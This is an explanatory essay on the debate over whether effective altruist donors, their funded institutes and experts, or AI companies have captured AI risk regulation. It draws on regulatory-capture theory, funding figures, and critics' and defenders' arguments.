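# Capture of AI risk regulation by expert and philanthropic networks

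## Regulatory capture and the donors, institutes and experts in AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and banks. In AI policy, critics now apply it to a less familiar group, the donor-funded network. This network consists of the foundations that pay for work on severe AI risk and the institutes, fellows and advocacy groups they fund. The risks range from AI-assisted attacks to human extinction, and the rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The network's members are unelected, but some of them work in government offices, sit on advisory bodies and help write the rules.

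Critics on the left and the right call this capture. Others reply that AI companies are the ones capturing regulation, or that governments lack expertise and have to get it from outside. Who is right depends largely on what "capture" means, and scholars have defined it in several ways.

### From truck weights to beliefs

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He started from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, shut out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive of these. American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year,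 because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner. Stigler thought voters would reject such a scheme in a direct and informed vote, but they cannot vote on every issue, so they leave wide discretion to representatives.

His evidence included the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence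 that organised interests got some of what they wanted, although the condition of the roads is also a public-interest reason for a weight limit.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, citing the line about regulation being acquired as the main example.

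Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. Because capture can be weak, finding it does not by itself justify scrapping a rule.

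Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, a form Stigler neglected, in which an industry weakens rules or their enforcement. The distinction matters for AI because critics accuse donors of obtaining rules stricter than the public needs, but accuse companies mostly of keeping rules weak. Dickinson (2026) shares Stigler's original worry, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology firms will shape AI-specific statutes and entrench themselves.

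Later scholars widened the theory beyond bribes, campaign money and job offers. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) described how a party can win through the volume of material it submits. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much a party may submit. A well-funded participant can therefore send letters, technical memoranda, comments and petitions for years. Groups with less money eventually can't keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from those that remain. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody intends to manipulate the process.

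Her cases were American pollution and toxics rules. Information capture can also happen without a flood of information, when a regulator depends on outsiders for what it knows and lacks the means to check it. This simpler version is probably the more serious one in AI policy, where few officials can examine a frontier model themselves.

Bank regulators before 2008 repeatedly took the banks' side on contested questions, and Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubted that self-interest explained all of it. He proposed that regulators lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. He tells of a bank executive who mistook a federal bank regulator for someone from the new consumer protection bureau, to which the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." Laboratory studies give his proposal some support.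 In one, players made better offers to participants whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.

Kwak calls this cultural capture and admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that it is very hard to demonstrate, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes. Carpenter and Moss accept the mechanism but hold it to the same standard of proof as other forms of capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and someone brought it about deliberately for private benefit.

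The broadest term is epistemic capture, meaning influence over what officials, researchers and journalists take to be true or worth worrying about. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, divide it into academic capture, through research funding and institutional partnerships, and media capture, through the framing of public debate. They have companies in mind, but the mechanism is the same whoever pays. Every successful argument changes what somebody believes, so influence counts as capture only if it comes from something other than the merits, such as control over which questions attract funding or which people officials regard as experts. Stigler could count pounds of payload, but nobody has a comparable measure of how many officials worry about one risk rather than another because of a grant. This problem helps explain why Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling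 Capture*, calls the concept of capture "much-abused".

### When the suspected captor is a donor

Capture theory allows for a foundation that funds AI-risk work to be a captor, though an unusual one. Such a foundation does not build the models that the rules govern, and it may have no profit at stake, although some funders have ties to AI companies. Stigler mentioned in passing an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state for its purposes. Carpenter and Moss say in a footnote that labour unions or certain activists could capture a regulation, because they might value a good such as safety more than the general public does.

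On that reading, the group's special interest is that its values differ from the public's. Suppose that a well-informed public would accept a one-year delay in new AI models in exchange for some reduction in risk, but a donor-funded group secures a rule that delays them by three years. The extra two years would result from capture, even though nobody made money from them.

Nobody knows what the well-informed public would accept. The cost of an oil quota shows up in the price of petrol, but the benefit of a rule against an AI catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree very widely about that. If the donors are right about the odds and weigh the harm roughly as other people would, their aim matches the public interest and there is no capture. So the charge of capture against donors cannot be settled without settling the argument about the risk, whereas the charge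 against a company that wants weaker safety rules can at least begin with its profits.

Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from who gains is also unreliable here. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, objected that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. When donors are involved, the search may identify the wrong party. If a licensing rule raises costs for start-ups, the largest AI companies gain, even if they opposed the rule and a foundation paid for the campaign behind it.

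In Wagner's account, the diffuse public loses because its representatives cannot afford to take part in long technical proceedings. Donors pay for people who can. A grant could therefore counter information capture by companies or enable it by donors, depending on whether the people it funds represent the public's concerns or mainly the funder's. Wagner's suggested remedies include stronger representation for the diffuse public interest, and citizen and science advisory panels.

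The nearest precedent is the accusation that environmental groups captured the US Environmental Protection Agency. Kwak mentions the charge and cites a published rebuttal. He also cites a more mundane explanation for the agency's outlook, which is that people who seek work at an environmental regulator probably already have strong views about the environment. From outside, this would look much like capture even if no group had captured the agency. The same self-selection surely happens in AI policy, since people who fear AI catastrophes have an obvious reason to apply for jobs that deal with them.

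### Expert communities and ordinary influence

Most influence on regulators is not capture. Kwak takes it as uncontroversial that interest groups try to persuade officials with argument and evidence, and Carpenter and Moss demand proof of intent, action and a shift away from the public interest before they describe influence as capture. Political scientists use a more neutral term, "epistemic community", for experts who share a cause. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy project.

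According to Haas, such communities gain influence when officials are uncertain about a problem, often after a shock or crisis, and turn to specialists to explain its causes and what might work. Sometimes officials only want cover for a policy they have already chosen, but the experts may then end up imposing views the officials never planned to adopt. If members of the community take posts in the administration, their influence can outlast the crisis. The special issue traced such episodes in nuclear arms control, whaling and ozone protection.

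Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by arguing that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. In the whaling case, the scientists who studied whales were the epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmentalist lobby were not. He also required a consensual knowledge base. His chart places groups that share a policy project, but whose knowledge is disputed or absent, among interest groups and social movements.

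The donor-funded network in AI fits most of this description. Its members share values, a causal story about how advanced AI could go wrong, and a policy project. Its knowledge base is weaker, because researchers outside the network dispute the causal story. It may be fairest to call the network either an emerging epistemic community or an interest group with unusually good credentials, depending on how its members treat contrary evidence. Haas's framework also does not establish that expert influence is democratic. He doubted that outsiders could evaluate a community's claims to validity, even when they agreed that the claims had some validity.

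Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Such research would miss the AI network, which includes philosophers, lawyers, former officials and grantmakers.

### Effective altruism and the main funders

Much of the network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. An explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard (2026) traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, launched GiveWell to measure how much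 good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophic risk. The focus on catastrophic risk owes much to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. It also owes much to the rationalists, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone.

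Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Forlini and Beatrice Nolan's *Fortune* article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). The article cites a 2024 survey that found the movement was about 70% left-leaning, 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. These figures describe the movement as a whole, not the people in AI policy, but they matter under Kwak's theory because people this similar already have an in-group.

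The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* explains the new name as a sign that it increasingly works for several donors, and reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year.

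Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on course for 2026. In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums cover technical safety research, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the field). They show how large the network is becoming, but give little indication of how much money goes into shaping rules. Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI, and GiveWell announced that the funder had set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends.

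Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund plans to give $20–40 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is at most about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. The bulletin also reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year.

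Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute makes grants but is better known for campaigning. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

Very few people decide where this money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, and a "tiny number" of advisers able to vet the opportunities. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving has an incentive to exaggerate the importance of a job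 it is advertising, but if the post is even roughly accurate, a handful of people's judgement about which risks matter has a large effect on which experts governments can consult.

### How money can reach a rule

Donors' money can travel from a foundation to a regulation by several routes:

- Salaries: a foundation pays people to work in a legislator's office or a government department, as the Horizon fellowship does in Washington.
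- Research: grants pay for the papers, model tests and risk estimates that officials read when they have no equivalent of their own.
- Drafting: staff at a funded group write bill text or technical standards and offer them to a legislator or an agency.
- Appointments: people from funded institutes take seats on advisory bodies or move into government posts.
- Advocacy: funded groups lobby, publish open letters, run advertisements and brief journalists.

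Cultural capture would most naturally occur through salaries and appointments, because they put people in the same offices and social circles as the officials who make decisions. Information capture would occur through research. Drafting is closest to Stigler's idea of capture, since the interested party writes the rule itself. Officials also get ordinary expertise through all of these routes, and companies use them too. Birhane and colleagues' taxonomy for the AI industry includes lobbying, research funding, public campaigns, direct involvement in rulemaking and the revolving door between companies and government.

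## The view that donor-funded networks have captured AI-risk policy

The people who say donors have captured AI-risk policy agree on little else, and most of them argue from particular grants and job moves. Put together as carefully as possible, their case goes like this:

1. A few donors pay for most of the work on severe AI risk.
2. The people they pay have defined the problem as catastrophe caused by future systems, and produce much of the research and forecasting that officials consult about it.
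3. Some of those people now work where governments write the rules.
4. No voter chose them or their donors, and no voter can remove them.
5. Officials have limited time and money, so attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of other things the public cares about.

If all of this is true, the rules will tend to follow the priorities of a small group, even if everyone in the group is sincere and no one conspires or profits.

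Few people dispute that donors built a route into government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The money created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The complaint that nobody voted for these people has force because the money is concentrated. Without that concentration, it would be weak, since nobody votes for civil servants, professors or company lobbyists either.

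### Weiss-Blatt's map and the $1 billion

One communication researcher, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, did much of the counting behind the right-wing and libertarian version of this view. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* (2023), she added up grants listed on the websites of effective altruist organisations and in two public sources, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's list of donations. She left out grants for nearer concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs. By her count, these organisations had put half a billion dollars into existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Smaller funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

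A year later her total was $1.6 billion, spread over hundreds of organisations. Most of the increase came from the discovery that the Future of Life Institute had turned a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for about $780 million, and all other donors together for some $155 million. On her figures, two sources therefore supplied about nine-tenths of the money, which strongly supports the claim that few donors matter.

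The total is a poorer measure of influence over rules. It adds grants already paid to a windfall that one institute may spend over many years, and it includes technical research that may never affect legislation. Two of the three Open Philanthropy categories she counted are for global catastrophic risks in general, although she regards them as different names for the same thing. Because she excluded money for AI ethics, her figures can't show that work on catastrophe crowds out work on ethics, which would require counting both.

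Weiss-Blatt concludes that the field is a "top-down movement" rather than a grassroots one. In a 2024 article she also argued that effective altruists had used global poverty as bait to recruit people they meant to steer towards AI risk. Drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, she collected old forum posts in which prominent members advised discretion. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI-risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The posts are good evidence that some leaders preferred discretion to candour, but much weaker evidence that the poverty work was a front, since the movement's donors still fund it, as Coefficient Giving does through GiveWell.

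The charge reached the White House in November 2025, when David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in the *Fortune* article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's figure of $1 billion to Weiss-Blatt. One of her posts on X shows how she arrived at it. Two summaries of public grant data had come to $500 million and $883 million. She pointed out that neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, added it to each, and described the result as "over $1 billion".

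Roughly half of the money behind the alleged plot came from a single gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency. The rest included years of grants for studying the risk as well as publicising it. Sacks still called the money "propaganda money". As evidence that it had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show much, and Weiss-Blatt herself has written in her newsletter, *AI Panic*, that extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public".

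More versions of this view appeared in 2026, as the Trump administration campaigned against effective altruism. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) estimated that six grantmakers aligned with the movement spent $1.25 billion in 2025 across all their causes, not only AI. The article objects to the movement's morals as much as its money. It says effective altruists give a stranger on another continent the same claim on them as their own daughter, and it argues that people with such values should not steer policy for everyone else. It describes something close to the capture by activists that Carpenter and Moss allow for.

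The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* (2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports. The center also places fellows in newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. If the funder shaped the coverage, this would be media capture of the sort that Birhane and colleagues attribute to companies. The Dossier has good evidence of the payments and placements, but it mostly infers the effect on coverage from the funder's views. Each article discloses the grant in a line at the end, though The Dossier complains that readers scroll past it.

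### The academic and left-wing version

Academic critics have paid more attention to how people in the field decide what counts as knowledge than to sums of money. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They examined four of its activities, which reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models at a technology company and follows safety research on the same forums. The student eventually realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping how journalists and policymakers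 think about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, a looser definition than Haas's. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to raise concerns about monoculture, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the "outsized policy sway" of a fairly small group. To address these concerns, it proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders could check them.

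The study is persuasive on how the community sustains itself, but less informative about whether it is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine rival communities in depth. People in most young fields have their own jargon and meeting places, and trust people they know. AI safety does seem to rely less on universities than most young fields do. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes researchers building their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

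Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more radical charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at most tasks). They place the people building such systems and the people warning about them in the same movement, which they say uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system for safety without knowing what it is for, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

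Some of the intellectual history behind AI-risk policy is easy to document. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to humanity's potential to become something posthuman. But this history is a poor guide to what a rule does. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents has the same effect whatever its drafter thinks of transhumanism.

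The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made the point more mildly in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that technical work on making models behave could not be enough, because the harm an AI system does depends on the institutions and people around it. They also argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should serve. Their version is harder to answer because it holds even if the experts are right about the danger. It would also apply to experts on bias and privacy if they received the grants instead.

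A body with "AI safety" in its remit will work on whatever the phrase covers, so its definition matters. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that work on bias, misinformation and privacy competes on its merits. They find that researchers and organisations often talk as if the phrase meant something narrower, chiefly catastrophe from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers stay largely within their own fields, with only fragile links between them.

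Those who argue that one side of the divided field crowds out the other usually say that it draws away attention, but the division alone does not prove this. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the long-term framing looks neutral because almost nobody favours extinction. According to the group, this apparent neutrality helps the framing draw attention to imagined catastrophes with very large hypothetical numbers attached, and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. The group also argues that the framing lets officials avoid democratic questions about trade-offs. This mechanism is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch does not measure how much crowding out has occurred.

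### Reich's objection to large foundations

Some of the complaint would apply whatever the donors cared about. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that big philanthropy is an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. A large foundation has no customers or voters to punish it for bad decisions. It can keep its reasoning largely private, and its founder's wishes can bind it indefinitely. In the United States, the public also bears part of the cost through tax relief.

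He defends foundations as a source of discovery, because they can pay for long, risky social experiments that companies and elected politicians would avoid, and public institutions can then decide whether to adopt the results. Grants for AI risk in the 2010s fit this defence fairly well, since the subject was obscure, any benefit was far off, and few governments would have paid for the work.

Reich's defence depends on public institutions independently judging the experiment once it is over. They cannot fully do so if the same donors pay for both the research and the staff who brief legislators on it. Donor money might be quite legitimate when it funds an unfashionable research programme, but much less so when it helps decide what the government does with the results.

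### The same facts, opposite remedies

Critics on the left and right often work from the same documents. When Politico reported in 2023 on donor-funded fellows in Washington, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) took the story as evidence of a scheme to produce policies that favour Silicon Valley. The Dossier associates the same fortune, Dustin Moskovitz's, with a "degrowth and anti-competitive ideology" aimed at the AI industry. The critics also name largely the same people, with Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried on almost every list.

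The critics disagree about who loses and what should change. Sacks says the losers are American companies racing China and everyone who would benefit from faster progress. The New Republic objected in 2026 to elite rule, arguing that effective altruism inclines its followers to defer to a chosen few, excuse concentrated wealth and power, and disregard other people's well-being and agency. Sacks wants an industry-friendly policy with little or no regulation. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build general intelligence, which would hurt AI companies far more than most of the rules Sacks opposes. Lazar and Nelson want more kinds of people to decide what the rules are for. If the donors withdrew, Sacks would hope for lighter rules, while most of the left-wing critics would hope for tighter rules on different harms.

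Critics with opposed politics agree on who pays whom, and they are probably right, but they do not agree on which way the donors have bent policy. Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense requires that the rules have moved away from the public interest in a particular direction, so the critics' agreement about funding gives only limited support to the claim of capture.

### From shared funding to shared control

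Nearly every version of the charge infers control from funding, and sometimes the inference is very weak. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) tied an open letter to effective altruism partly because a leader of one supporting group had opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 and spoken at a conference in 2016. This is evidence that the leader was acquainted with the movement. Evidence of control would show that a funder chose its grantees' positions or stopped funding grantees who departed from them.

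There is some evidence that funders shape what grantees produce. Weiss-Blatt writes that Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that received about $4.3 million from Open Philanthropy, reported discussing with the funder how a video could lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole". She also reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, in part for "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk. She put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funding at over 90% in 2023, the year the centre organised a public statement ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A group so dependent on one donor is presumably reluctant to displease it. However, none of these examples shows a funder dictating a position on a bill.

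The positions vary a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, while the later *A Narrow Path* called for a twenty-year one. According to Weiss-Blatt, the Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute set its threshold for stringent regulation a hundred times higher. Gladstone AI wrote one of the harshest plans on her list under a contract with the US government, and it raised the possibility of jail for people who release dangerous models. Stop AI, a protest group with some of the most extreme demands, has no large donor.

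A draft bill in Congress provided a better test in June 2026. The Great American AI Act would require developers of frontier models to undergo regular independent audits and would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. In exchange, it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), AI safety advocates split over whether to accept. Some thought federal audits justified blocking state laws, while critics feared that states would lose the power to tighten their own rules. A centrally controlled network would probably have settled such an important question in private. But the disagreement was about means, and both sides assumed that catastrophic risk needs legislation.

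Donors' choices about whom to fund explain this pattern better than orders from donors do. They look for people who already think catastrophe is likely enough to be worth working on, then leave them free to disagree about what to do. Those disagreements are real, but the donors' choices still determine which views have full-time staff in Washington and which depend on academics' spare time. The claim that donors coordinate the network is poorly supported, but there is much better support for the claim that a few grantmakers have a large say in who gets heard, which is enough for Reich's objection.

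Those accused have mostly responded to the stronger claim. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but the democratic objection is about who gets a hearing, so it would stand even if the wealthy people were correct.

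In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism blamed some of the hostility to effective altruism on ideas "just strange enough" for people to misread them. His organisation supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader. The lack of a leader is a fair answer to talk of a conspiracy, but a leaderless movement can still depend on a handful of grantmakers. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the same conference in New York, praised the movement's work on AI safety, saying that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today, a description the movement's critics could also accept.

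## The view that AI companies are the ones capturing regulation

By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), compared with about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving this year. Many people therefore think that critics of the donor-funded network are blaming the wrong group, and that AI companies are the ones capturing regulation.

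People who say AI companies are capturing regulation disagree about what the companies want. Some say the leading companies want strict safety rules because the rules will burden smaller rivals. Others say the companies want weak rules or none, and work to get them. A company could do both, on different bills or in different years, but evidence for one claim is usually evidence against the other.

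### How a strict rule could protect large companies

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A company has to write the policies, hire the staff and pay for the tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hold a licence and pass yearly tests, at a cost of $10 million a year each. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

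| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Challenger | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, Start-up closes. If it would have grown and taken $30 million a year of Giant's profit, the law costs Giant $10 million and saves it $30 million. Giant then has a financial reason to lobby for the law even if the tests are useless. With the exemption, Start-up survives and Giant loses that benefit. But Challenger still pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as Giant does, so Giant may still gain more from the law than it pays.

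Erick Erickson's Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with liability. An audit is a fixed cost, while liability grows with what a product does, so a large company looking for protection should prefer audits to lawsuits. Dickinson would likewise leave AI mostly to general law, including tort law. However, a small company that causes a catastrophe cannot pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. This is a reason to set safety rules in advance that is unrelated to protecting market share.

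Self-serving rules are hard to justify to voters. The economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model explains how they can pass anyway. It is named after American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied a public argument that the bootleggers could never have made themselves, and the two groups did not need to like each other or even speak.

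The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. In its account, they meet repeatedly with legislators, most of whom start with little knowledge of the field, and teach them which problems to take seriously. Company experts, who understand the technology better than any official, can then influence the details, for example by defining the regulated categories so that the costs fall on others, including future companies that have no lobbyists yet to object.

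R Street also suggests why AI companies might well want the state to reduce competition. Five or six companies have traded the lead in AI, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This establishes motive and opportunity, but R Street does not identify an AI safety law that a company has used for this purpose. It recommends "private ordering", in which standards bodies, insurers and other private institutions take the place of new public rules. That would not obviously limit the large companies' influence, since several of them founded the Partnership on AI, one of R Street's examples.

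*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that even widely supported rules are susceptible to it. Metcalf describes capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This is narrower than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It nearly rules out donors who make no money from the rules, and it makes companies the obvious candidates. The article also criticises several proposals for reducing the danger. Metcalf is warning about rules that governments might write, so the article cannot show that anyone has captured an existing one.

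### Ball's case against a central regulator

The policy analyst Dean Ball made the most careful version of the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it is less hostile to AI companies than one might expect. Ball starts from public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. He accepts that regulators can come to depend on the industry they oversee.

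But Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries at least as much about others whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies. These groups include some of the most powerful lobbies in the United States, and a single AI regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They could, for instance, push for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball thinks such conflicts are political and that legislatures should settle them in the open, because an agency would treat them as technical.

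Ball proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Critics such as Erickson fear that large companies are seeking exactly this protection. Ball also expects that the private regulators could find ample funding, partly because philanthropists are so interested in AI governance. A scheme meant to avoid capture by industry would then give donors a direct way to pay for regulators, although Ball counts on competition between the bodies to limit the damage.

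### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of this kind came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

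Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

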